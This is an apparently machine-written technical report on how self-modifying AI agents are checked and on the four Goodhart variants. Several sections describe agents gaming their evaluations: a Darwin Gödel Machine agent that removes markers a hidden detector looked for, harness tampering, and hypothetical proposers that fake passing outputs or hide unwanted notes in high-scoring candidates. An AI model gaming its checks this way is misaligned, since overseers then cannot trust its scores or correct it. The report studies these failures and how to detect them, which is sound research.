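# The four Goodhart variants and the checks used on self-modifying agents

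## How self-modifying agents change themselves and how the changes are checked

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that proposes lasting changes to its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights. Most current ones consist of a language model and a harness, the code that runs the model, gives it tools, and often scores and records its work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by the part that changes. Some retrain the model's weights, which is slower but builds the gain into the model across many kinds of task. Others rewrite only the harness, which is faster and easier to undo.

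A self-modifying system needs a check, meaning a procedure that determines which proposed changes stay. Nearly every check relies on a measure, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or programs start optimising for it.

### One round of the loop

Self-modifying agents change in rounds. Each round starts with the current version of the agent, called the incumbent. A proposer, usually a language model and often the incumbent itself, reads a record of the incumbent's past performance and writes a change. The incumbent with that change applied is the candidate. The candidate attempts a set of tasks, the check scores the results, and the loop keeps or discards the candidate. The next round starts from whichever version was kept.

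*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a nearly minimal version of this. A model works under its current harness, receives evidence from its own execution traces, and proposes small edits to the parts of the harness that the experimenters allow it to change. Each edit must be accompanied by the behaviour it should change and the evidence that motivates it. It must then pass regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. The model, evaluator and benchmark protocol stay the same throughout, so any gain has to come from the edits.

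Another survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), sets a stricter condition for calling this self-improvement. The agent must keep the update as one of its own components and use it in later work, and a comparison with the agent before the update, under similar conditions, must show a benefit. An agent that corrects a mistake but keeps nothing from the correction does not qualify.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

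*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that several later ones extend or use as a baseline. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses benchmark results instead of a proof to judge changes, and it keeps many variants at once, an idea taken from evolution.

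A DGM agent is a Python codebase around a language model with frozen weights. The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from 2024. The agent may rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but it may not alter the model or the outer process that stores agents and picks which to modify next. The starting agent was deliberately simple, with a command shell and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files.

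In each round the outer process draws a parent from the archive, the store of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the fix it attempted, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. o1 then describes one general improvement in the form of a GitHub issue. The parent works on that issue as it would on any coding task, but in its own repository. The resulting child is tested on the benchmark in stages: ten tasks to see whether it can still edit code, fifty more if it can, and another 140 if it solves over 40% of the first sixty and ranks among the top two agents in the archive.

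The rule for entering the archive is surprisingly lax. A child gets in if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. The score matters later, when the outer process chooses parents. An agent with score α (the share of tasks it solved) and n working children receives the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent at 20% has about 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are nearly level. Weak agents therefore always keep some chance of producing descendants. This turned out to matter, because the lineage of the best agent in the main run passes through two children that scored worse than their parents.

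Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a staged subset of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of real issues from Python projects. The best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The run lasted about two weeks and cost around $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were ones a human engineer might have made, such as an editor that can show a range of lines and replace a single string, a retry when the agent's patch is empty or touches only test files, and several attempts at a task with another model choosing between them.

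The 50.0% score probably overstates the agent's ability a little, because it is the best result from about eighty agents and the same tasks were used to guide the search. Still, there is evidence that much of the gain was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run, without further changes, solved 28.9% of the tasks on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

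Other systems differ in which parts can be edited. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024), a fixed "meta agent" writes new agents by programming a single function for each and never edits itself. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the agent, SICA, may edit its whole Python codebase, and the best-scoring version so far makes the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM so that the agent can also rewrite the step that works out what to improve, which was fixed by hand in the DGM. The agent still cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the model or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen.

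### Score, true value and the kinds of check

An agent's true value, written G, is how good it is at what the operators of such a loop want it to do. No loop has access to G, so it uses a score, written M, which is whatever the check measures. In the DGM, M is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves, and G is something like skill at software work, including work on the agent's own code. Zhang and colleagues explicitly list as a key assumption that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify.

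Designers can also construct M more deliberately. Robeyns and colleagues rank versions of SICA by a utility that weights benchmark performance at one half and cost and time at one quarter each, with a penalty for tasks that run past the time limit. The cost term falls linearly as cost rises, up to a cap of $10 per problem. An agent below the cap that saves $2 per problem therefore gains as much utility as one that raises its benchmark score by ten percentage points. The operators might not accept that trade, since the weights are only the designers' guess at their preferences.

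A check can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance keeps a change that does not improve true value, for instance one that raises M while G stays the same or falls. A false rejection discards a change that would have improved G. In the DGM, both errors are matters of degree because an agent's score only changes its odds of becoming a parent. An overrated child gets more descendants than its true value warrants, while an underrated one stays in the archive with a small chance of selection. The DGM permanently discards only children that fail to compile or can no longer edit code.

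Six kinds of check cover most of what people have built or proposed:

- A test suite runs the candidate on fixed tasks and counts how many of its answers pass fixed tests, as SWE-bench does for the DGM.
- Some checks consist of tests or scoring code that sits among the files the agent may edit.
- Held-out tasks are tasks that the proposer has not seen, and they are sealed if it never sees the scores on them either.
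- A judge model is a language model or a learned reward model that grades the agent's outputs, or the changes themselves.
- In human review a person reads the change or its results and approves it or turns it down.
- A proof requirement admits a change only when the system can derive, from stated axioms, that the change is beneficial.

Human review of self-modifying programs predates language models. Ren and colleagues note that the success of EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand. By contrast, the experimenters monitored the DGM's runs, but no person had to approve a change before it entered the archive.

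Loops often contain more than one kind of check, and these may not all decide which changes are accepted. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses 48 programming problems to decide which agents survive, which become parents and which one the search returns. Another 100 held-out problems are used only to grade the returned agent, so they make the reported score more trustworthy but don't prevent false acceptances during the search. AIDE², which Darzi and colleagues cite, runs a hidden evaluation inside the loop and keeps a rewrite only after that evaluation.

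### How this differs from choosing a finished product

A self-modifying agent changes in response to choices based on a score, so a wrong choice can affect its later versions, and the agent can also write the test that produces the score. Neither problem arises when a company uses a score to pick one of five finished coding agents. The company may well pick the wrong one, but the choice doesn't change the agents, and none of them wrote the test.

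Every later version inherits an accepted change, so a faulty change that passes the check becomes part of the code that writes the next one. Even a fairly accurate check lets some through over a long run. If one accepted change in twenty is a false acceptance, and the errors are independent, a lineage of twenty accepted changes has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. Many such changes will be harmless, but the DGM experiments give an idea of how much harm the bad ones can do. Zhang and colleagues ran a version that had no archive and always built on its latest working version. It reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system, and only 32.5% of the agents it generated could still edit code, compared with 51.3%. The archive helps because the search can go back to an agent from before the damage, but this depends on the damage showing up in the score. If a bad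 change raises M, the agent that carries it gets more descendants, and the archive then helps the change spread.

Meanwhile, the proposer learns from earlier decisions. In the DGM, the model that diagnoses failures even reads the private tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding answers would be an easy way to score well, but report that they found no sign of it when they inspected the logs and changes by hand.

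In *Hyperagents*, the meta agent, which writes the changes, can read the whole archive and all past evaluations. Over successive rounds it built itself a performance tracker and a memory. One of its tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. A memory entry records that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%, from 61% two generations earlier. By then the meta agent was aiming at particular scores, and its notes for the next change set a target of 62–64% accuracy and a rejection rate of 55–65%.

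This skill at producing improvements also transferred to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from runs on paper review and robotics and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the best agents they produced reached a median score of 0.630 on held-out test tasks, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent. Part of that gap is due to formatting, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and fixing the format alone would have raised the score.

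A proposer can do worse when it is given more of its past designs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) compares ADAS-style proposers given different amounts of this history. Those given the accumulated record of earlier designs did worse than those given only the initial library of agents, and those given only the seven highest-scoring designs did best. If this result holds more widely, the most effective proposers will be those that learn from high-scoring designs, which may rank highly because of a flaw in the score.

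Finally, the check may lie inside the code that the agent can edit. Robeyns and colleagues defined and curated two of SICA's benchmark tests, one of file editing and one of finding definitions in a codebase, entirely within the agent's own codebase. Hiding the scoring functions from the agent does not fully prevent gaming. In a side experiment with the DGM, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that a hidden detection function searched for. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses the term harness tampering for changes that raise measured performance without a corresponding gain in real capability. *Hyperagents* keeps the evaluator out of the agent's reach partly to prevent such gaming. Zhang and colleagues also observe that every implemented system has some fixed boundary of this sort, and they propose future work on letting the agent modify the evaluation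 protocol as well.

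## What the four Goodhart variants say about a check

A score can diverge from true value for several reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another. Scoring a candidate five times instead of once makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't help if the candidate has rewritten the tests. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four such reasons, which it calls the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. It expands an earlier discussion in which Garrabrant counted at least four mechanisms. The paper's examples come from wind measurement, schools and a bounty on cobras, so each variant needs some adapting before it applies to a check on an agent's changes.

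### The regulator and the agent

The paper describes a system with many possible states and a regulator who wants a state with a high G. The regulator selects using only M, choosing a threshold c and permitting only the states where M is at least c. For a self-modifying agent, the states are the versions that the loop could produce, and the regulator is whoever runs the loop. That person or group chooses the score and the acceptance rule, even when a program applies the rule. A footnote adds that selection can also be evolutionary, where the states selected in one generation affect which states are likely in the next. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine works this way.

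The paper's "agent" is a second actor whose goals differ from the regulator's, which in a self-modifying loop is the proposer. But the proposer also works for the operators, so it can be unclear whether to treat it as part of the regulator or as a separate agent. The paper's example of a teacher who alters test scores has the same ambiguity. Altering the scores is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, and adversarial Goodhart if the teacher is an agent regulated by someone else. A workable rule is to treat the proposer as the operators' instrument while its changes aim to improve the self-modifying agent, and as a separate agent once its changes serve some other goal and depend on what it knows about the check.

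Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, but causal Goodhart requires an intervention. A company that picks one of five finished coding agents is only selecting, so it cannot produce the causal variant. In a self-modifying loop, the proposer intervenes on the code and the check then selects among the results, so all four variants can occur in a single round.

The examples below all use the same imaginary coding agent, which fixes bugs in Python projects. G is how well it does this for the projects' maintainers. In each round, the proposer writes eight candidates, and each candidate attempts 280 bugs with a limit of thirty minutes per bug. M is the percentage of bugs for which the project's tests pass afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) do not explain how to tell which variant is at work in a running system, so the practical tests below are this report's own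 working interpretation of their definitions.

### Regressional Goodhart

Selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the true value. The paper's simple model is M = G + normal(μ, σ²), where M is the score, G is the true value, and the normal term is random error. A candidate with a very high M probably has a fairly high G, but random error probably also raised its score. Its G is therefore predictably lower than its M, even if the error averages zero across all candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the most fundamental, and unavoidable, because every inexact measure is subject to it.

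*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis. In its example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an unbiased error with a standard deviation of one. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average.

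For the coding agent, let M and G now stand for gains over the incumbent, in percentage points. Suppose that the true gains of proposed changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the error in a score has a standard deviation of 3 points. (An agent with an even chance on each of 280 tasks would have an error of about that size.) Suppose also that the operators have run the incumbent often enough to know its score almost exactly. Writing σ_G and σ_E for the two standard deviations, the expected true gain of a candidate is

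E[G | M] = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²) × M = 1 / (1 + 9) × M = M / 10

Only a tenth of the variance in the measured gains comes from real differences between candidates, so on average a tenth of a measured gain is real.

The measured gains have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 points. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the eight candidates has an average measured gain of about 4.5 points, but an expected true gain of only about 0.45. A candidate with that score has about a 32% chance of being worse than the incumbent, in which case accepting it is a false acceptance.

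Writing more candidates mostly raises the score. With thirty of them the best one scores about +6.5, but its expected worth is only +0.65. Scoring each candidate several times and averaging does more:

| Scorings per candidate | Standard deviation of error | Real share of a measured gain | Best of eight: measured gain | Best of eight: expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 10% | +4.5 | +0.45 |
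| 4 | 1.5 | 31% | +2.6 | +0.79 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 50% | +2.0 | +1.01 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 80% | +1.6 | +1.27 |
| no error at all | 0 | 100% | +1.4 | +1.42 |

With 32 scorings, the operators could expect a true gain of about 0.65 points from testing 32 candidates once each, or 0.79 points from testing eight candidates four times each.

This correction is called shrinkage. If every candidate has the same error, it leaves the ranking unchanged, because it divides all the gains by the same number. The ranking can change when some candidates have been tested more than others. A gain of 4 points from one scoring shrinks to 0.4, while a gain of 1.5 points averaged over nine scorings shrinks to 0.75. This applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its weaker children on ten or sixty tasks and its stronger ones on 200.

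Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply a more general version of the correction to product experiments at Meta. Their estimate is a weighted average of the measured effect and the expected mean of true effects, with more weight on the mean when the measurement is noisier. They prove that this estimate needs no further correction for picking the winners, provided that the changes are separate draws from the population the estimate assumes. It does need one if somebody tests a single change many times and looks only at the tests it passed. On 167 experiments that Meta had repeated, shrinking every estimate by the same rule reduced the mean absolute error by 12% compared with using the raw measurements, and adapting the amount of shrinkage to each experiment reduced it by 21%. The correction helps less here than in the example,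 where the noise is large compared with the true gains.

The figures for the coding agent depend on three assumptions:

- True gains average zero. If the typical proposed change instead costs the agent one point, a candidate that scores +4.5 has an expected true gain of −0.45 (nine tenths of −1 plus one tenth of 4.5), and the loop should reject it.
- The errors are independent of each other and of the true gains. They are not if the operators compare all eight candidates with one noisy run of the incumbent, because an unlucky run then inflates all eight gains together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the law without assuming that goal and error are independent.
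- Both distributions are normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the error has a long tail, optimising the score can even lower true value.

Operators can test for regressional Goodhart by scoring the winner again on fresh tasks of the same kind. If luck produced the gain, most of it disappears, and in the example +4.5 should fall to around +0.45. A single new scoring has the same 3-point error as the first, so the operators need several.

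Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this on a large scale in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They also model a score as true quality plus noise that averages zero. On four agent benchmarks they measured noise with a standard deviation of between 1.0 and 4.5 points, so the 3 points in the example are realistic. They then re-scored versions produced by SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, two methods that evolve an agent's written instructions. They covered every version from eight runs of each method on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The loops had scored each version with one attempt per task, and the re-scoring used eight. The gains recorded inside the loops had grown to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but in the re-scoring they were between −3.2 and +0.4.

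Zeng and colleagues re-scored on the same tasks, which removed the luck in individual attempts but not the luck of drawing tasks that happen to suit a candidate. Fresh tasks remove both kinds of luck. The negative values also suggest that the first assumption may fail in practice, because if proposed changes were harmless on average, choosing by a noisy score should still bring a small true gain.

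### Extremal Goodhart

Selecting for a high score can also push an agent into conditions where the old relation between score and true value no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In model insufficiency, the relation was always an approximation. The simple model is M = G + G′, where the error G′ is small in the states people have observed and larger elsewhere. For example, someone might fit a simple curve to data because the higher-order terms are negligible in the observed range, and selection then moves the system to a range where they matter. In a change of regime, the relation is correct where people have observed it, but a different one applies above some score a. The model is G = M + x up to a, and G = M + y above it. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it can tolerate.

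*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failure often comes with little or no warning, because the score may look perfectly reliable while optimisation is still weak.

Suppose the imaginary coding agent initially spends ten of its thirty minutes reading code before it edits anything, and much of this reading is useless. Cutting the reading by r minutes lets the agent finish more tasks in time and raises M by r points. The true gain, the rise in G, is r − 0.1r² points, because the agent increasingly misses code that its fix will break. After a cut of one minute, M is up by 1 point and G by 0.9, a gap nobody would notice. G's gain peaks at 2.5 points after a cut of five minutes. After a cut of nine minutes, M is up by 9 points, but G's gain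 has fallen back to 0.9.

A change of regime, as distinct from model insufficiency, would occur if 8% of the tasks had faulty tests that reject every correct fix. Up to a score of 92%, the agent could raise its score by fixing more bugs. Above 92%, it could do so only by writing some wrong fixes that pass the faulty tests.

In both cases, the gain would remain after re-scoring on fresh tasks of the same kind, because those tasks have the same time limit or the same sort of faulty tests. The practical test for extremal Goodhart is to give both the candidate and the incumbent longer time limits or a different range of tasks. With two hours per bug, the incumbent's extra reading would no longer stop it from finishing tasks, and it would overtake the candidate that reads for one minute. The new conditions have to be closer to what the operators care about, because otherwise a reversal shows only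 that the candidate has become more specialised.

Zeng and colleagues happened to vary this condition too. They ran 100 proposed skills (written instructions for an agent) on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, once under the benchmark's own time limits and once with two hours per task. Average success rose from 39.7% to 49.2%, while the best skill's lead over the average was 8.4 points under the benchmark's limits and 8.3 with two hours. This is weak evidence that the short limits didn't distort the comparison. A real test would follow the same skill under both limits. Each lead also depends on the highest of 100 averages, each taken over 160 attempts with a standard error of up to 4 points, so luck could account for much of it.

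Another response is to select less strongly. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, in which an agent draws options from a trusted distribution and picks at random among the top fraction f of them. If the average error under that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. For example, if ordinary, trusted changes to the coding agent have an average error of 0.2 points, a loop that accepts a random change from the top tenth has an expected overestimate of at most 2 points. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from. A self-modifying agent that quantilizes also has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing rule when it rewrites itself.

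Manheim's simpler advice in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) is not to move too quickly towards higher scores without checking externally, especially outside the range of past samples. For a loop, this would mean running the longer-limit test whenever a candidate's score or behaviour goes well beyond that of earlier versions, not just at the end.

### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart requires neither luck nor extreme conditions. Two things go together, someone acts to raise one of them, and the action changes the relation between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and whose windmills then slow the wind. They separate three cases by the place where the regulator intervenes:

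- In shared cause intervention, some factor X raises both G and M, and the regulator pushes X to its maximum. G may well improve, but from then on only the error terms relate M to G, so M becomes a worse guide.
- In intermediary intervention, G affects M through X, and the regulator sets X directly. This can raise M and need not affect G at all.
- In metric manipulation, the regulator sets M itself.

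Each case has a counterpart in the coding agent. The proposer might make every candidate run the project's tests before it submits a fix, which is a real improvement. But a high score used to be partly a sign that an agent tested its work, and now that they all do, the operators learn less from the remaining differences in score. This is the shared cause case, and it harms later choices between candidates. A change to the scoring program that counts timed-out tasks as passed is metric manipulation.

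The intermediary case is easier to mistake for progress, and it can happen even when the proposer is only trying to improve the agent. Fixing a bug often stops a program from crashing, and a program that doesn't crash passes more tests. For example, the proposer might read the logs of failed tasks, find that many end in an error, and add an instruction to wrap each edited function in code that catches every error and returns an empty result. M then rises by six points, but the agent fixes no more bugs than before, and users get blank output instead of an error message.

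Manheim considers regressional and extremal Goodhart mistakes of over-optimisation. He worries more about causal Goodhart, because it can occur as soon as a regulator is free to act on a complex system, and caution protects less well against it.

The practical test for causal Goodhart has two parts. The operators first add only the suspected feature to the incumbent, or remove only that feature from the candidate, and score the result. This identifies the source of the gain but not whether the gain is real, since a real improvement, such as a better file editor, can also be a single feature. They then repair the scoring so that the suspected shortcut no longer raises the score, and score both versions again. For the coding agent, they could add tests that compare the returned values with the correct ones, which would remove a gain that comes from catching errors but not one that comes from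 a better editor.

Zeng and colleagues examined the evolved instructions behind the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and gave only that rule to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, this single sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule typically exploited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. They then repaired the evaluations, either by restoring the official version or by grading answers for their meaning, and re-scored the same instructions. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

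Part of that fall may be a ceiling effect, because the original agent had little room to improve on several of the repaired benchmarks. Some operators might also count an answer in the required format as part of true value. Even so, the experiment shows how causal and regressional failures interact. A noisy check has trouble detecting a real improvement of one or two points, but it readily accepts a shortcut that raises scores on nearly every task.

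### Adversarial Goodhart

The adversarial variant needs a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two situations. In one, the agent has its own goal from the start and takes advantage of the regulator's selection. In the other, the regulator's incentives give the agent a reason to raise the score.

The first situation includes the case the paper calls Campbell's law. The regulator selects on M_R = G_R + X, where X is the part of the score unrelated to the regulator's goal. The agent sees this and selects on its own measure, M_A = G_A × X, which is high when its own goal and X are both high. When the regulator then picks the states with the highest M_R, it also tends to pick states with high X, and therefore high G_A. If X varies around zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A over all possible states but becomes correlated with it among the states the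 regulator selects.

Suppose the coding agent's proposer favours versions that carry a large file of its own notes, which the operators do not want. It writes eight candidates and exploits the fact that 40 of the 280 tasks count as passed as soon as an output file exists. Some of the candidates create empty output files, and the proposer puts the notes only in those. These candidates score highest, and the check accepts one of them. Nobody has changed the tests or the scoring program, and the acceptance rule has worked as designed.

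The second situation, the cobra effect, is named after a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the model, the regulator adds the score to the agent's existing goal, which becomes G_A + M_R. A loop does this when it trains a proposer on its candidates' scores or instructs it to maximise them. In a normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of M that the regulator ignored, perhaps because it had never varied. For example, the coding agent's scoring program might reuse saved results whenever it finds a file of them. No earlier version of the agent had written such a file, but a new candidate writes one that marks every task as passed.

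In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only adds selection pressure, which makes a regressional or extremal failure worse. For example, the proposer could submit one worthless change thirty times with different variable names. With an error of 3 points, the best of the thirty would score about +6.1 by luck alone. The shrinkage formula would still assign it +0.6, because it treats the thirty submissions as thirty different changes. Mudd and colleagues require an extra adjustment in this situation.

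*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "Campbell regime" for cases where an agent is capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself. This differs from the 2018 model of Campbell's law, in which the agent only exploits the way the evaluation selects and leaves the evaluation intact.

This can happen even if nobody builds a hostile proposer. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and rich enough space will find some elements that implement adversarial strategies. A loop that searches over agent code and keeps whatever scores well could in principle find one by accident.

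The practical test for adversarial Goodhart is to vary what the proposer knows about the check. The operators run the same proposer from the same incumbent several times, letting it read the tests, the scoring program and past scores in only half of the runs. They then grade the winners from both halves independently of the check, for instance by having maintainers examine a sample of the fixes. If the gap between M and the independent grade is wider in the informed runs, the proposer is using its knowledge of the check to raise M by means other than improving true value. A higher M alone would prove little, because detailed knowledge of failures also helps with honest repairs.

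A small gap is harder to interpret. In the side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent removed its markers even though it could not see the function that detected them. A capable proposer may infer how a hidden check works from its purpose alone, and both halves would then show the same gap. Demski and Garrabrant also expect adversarial behaviour to be the hardest kind to observe while optimisation is weak, so a good result with one proposer is little evidence about a stronger successor.

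### Running the tests together

Re-scoring on fresh tasks should come first. The other three tests also involve new scores, so a gain that was only luck would disappear in them too, and the operators might wrongly blame the time limit or the grader. If the gain has already held up on fresh tasks, its disappearance under a longer limit or a repaired grader is much stronger evidence that the original limit or grader produced it.

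An adversarial agent can exploit noise, push the system into extreme conditions or intervene on causes, which are the same mechanisms as in the other three variants. The first three tests therefore help identify the mechanism, while the adversarial test helps identify how it arose. This affects the repair, because correcting a quirk in the grader may be enough if the proposer stumbled on it, but a proposer that was searching for quirks will probably find another.

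A loop also needs to repeat the tests as it runs. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A loop that passes all four tests in its tenth round may have passed some of them only because its proposer was not yet optimising strongly enough to produce the failures they test for.

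## Fixed test suites and benchmark scores

The operators of a loop write or borrow a test suite once and reuse it in every round. The proposer may be able to read the tests and usually learns something from the scores, but it cannot edit either. This restriction prevents tampering but does much less to prevent lucky scores or shortcuts that the tests happen to reward.

### How a pass rate becomes a decision

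A loop needs a rule for turning pass rates into decisions, and these rules differ mainly in how large a lead they require. When Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite on Terminal-Bench, it accepted an edit only if the edit raised the score on 18 validation tasks. On three other benchmarks, it raised the score that later edits had to beat only when an edit led by at least two points. In GEPA, a new prompt must first beat its parent on three training tasks. The loop then scores the prompt on the validation tasks and draws later parents from the prompts that do best on particular tasks. Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code, produces five versions and returns the one with the highest training score.

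Some rules even accept ties. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps any change that leaves the score on 20 validation tasks at least as high as before. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and the loop scores the candidate and the incumbent once each. A change that has no effect then passes about 56% of the time. A harmful change that lowers the agent's chance on every task from 50% to 45% still passes about 44% of the time. Rejecting ties would reduce these figures to 44% and 32%, but it would also discard more of the changes that help.

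### Luck in the scores

Zeng and colleagues think this kind of noise is the main reason self-modifying agents so often stall. According to their resolution hypothesis, the bottleneck is identifying which changes help, not proposing them. They define a check's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise.

They split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

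Var(score) = σ² + τ²

The first part, σ², is evaluation noise, the variation in score when the same version of an agent attempts the same tasks again. The second, τ², is run-to-run variance, the variation in true quality among the agents that different runs of the same method produce. Only σ² affects a loop that compares one candidate with one incumbent, while both affect a researcher's comparison of two methods.

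To measure them, Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods on up to six models and four benchmarks, usually eight times each, for a total of 1,030 evolution runs and more than 2.1 million attempts at test tasks. They estimated σ² from repeated scorings of the same version. For τ², they took the variance of the runs' average scores and subtracted the noise remaining in those averages.

If someone runs a method once and scores the result once, the score typically has a standard deviation of between 1.7 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Published differences are of about the same size. In 171 results from nine papers, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results came with an estimate of variance. The number of runs that each method needs before a true difference of Δ points becomes detectable is

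N ≥ 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

where α is the accepted risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, 1 − β is the chance of detecting one that does, and the z values are quantiles of the normal distribution. For the usual choices of 5% and 80%, the two z values add up to 2.80. Detecting a difference of 3.4 points then takes about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, a results table picks the best of four methods 33% of the time, while guessing would pick it 25% of the time.

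The formula also works for a single decision inside a loop if τ² is left out and N counts scorings. Evaluation noise on Terminal-Bench is about 4 points, so detecting a candidate that is truly 3.4 points better takes about 22 scorings each of the candidate and the incumbent. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 250 each. These figures assume the benchmark's 53 test tasks. The loops score each candidate only once when choosing, and they use 18 validation tasks, where the noise should be about 1.7 times as large and the required number of scorings about three times as high.

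#### Choosing between candidates

Zeng and colleagues tested selection directly with 100 skills on eleven Terminal-Bench tasks. Each selection rule used one attempt per skill and task, except the rules taken from SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used two. The researchers measured how good each skill really was with at least six further attempts that the selection rules did not use.

| Way of choosing | Picks the better of two skills | Accepted skills that are worse than the original agent |
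|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.0% | 30.5% (±14.0) |
| Pass or fail on one attempt | 49.7% | 62.1% (±42.9) |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 48.6% | 59.4% (±46.2) |
| GEPA's rule | 48.6% | 31.6% (±14.5) |
| Judge model scores each attempt | 45.4% | 39.9% (±17.5) |
| Judge model compares two attempts | 49.0% | 57.6% (±23.3) |
| Judge model looks for errors, then scores | 46.9% | 39.0% (±15.6) |

No method beat chance at picking the better skill. The values in the right-hand column are too uncertain to show whether some methods do worse than random acceptance.

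The judge models did not do better, even though they read the whole attempt and not just its result. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a judge adds its own reading errors to the noise already present in the attempt. However, all three judge rows come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model that had also carried out the tasks, so a stronger judge might do better.

The test also seems harsher than a real loop in one respect. Zeng and colleagues report selection separately for each task, where a selector has one or two results per skill, but a real loop adds up results over 18 or more tasks. The re-scored SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA runs are therefore better evidence about real loops, and almost none of their recorded gains remained after re-scoring.

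The hypothesis also requires good candidates that selection misses. In the other set of 100 skills, which was scored under two time limits, a random skill succeeded 49.2% of the time with the longer limit. Zeng and colleagues estimate that the best skill for each task would reach 61.8%. But the same procedure gave 58.4% on simulated sets of equally good skills, so most of the difference comes from the estimation, and only the remaining 3.4 points are evidence for real differences. Changing one setting of the estimate moves this figure between 2.2 and 6.4 points, and the low end is not distinguishable from chance. Helpful changes probably exist, but they are small, and a proposer that found larger ones would also relieve the bottleneck.

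#### How the errors build up

Errors in selection accumulate from round to round. All runs of a method start from the same agent, so the variance between runs is zero at first. By the last round of the SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA runs, it had grown to between 4.2 and 24.5 squared points, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points. Zeng and colleagues compare this to an unguided random walk. The runs diverge because each accepts different changes that scored well by chance.

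A false acceptance can also cause false rejections later. In some runs, an ordinary candidate happened to score around 80% and became the incumbent. Later candidates could not beat that score, even when they were better, and these runs stalled within four rounds.

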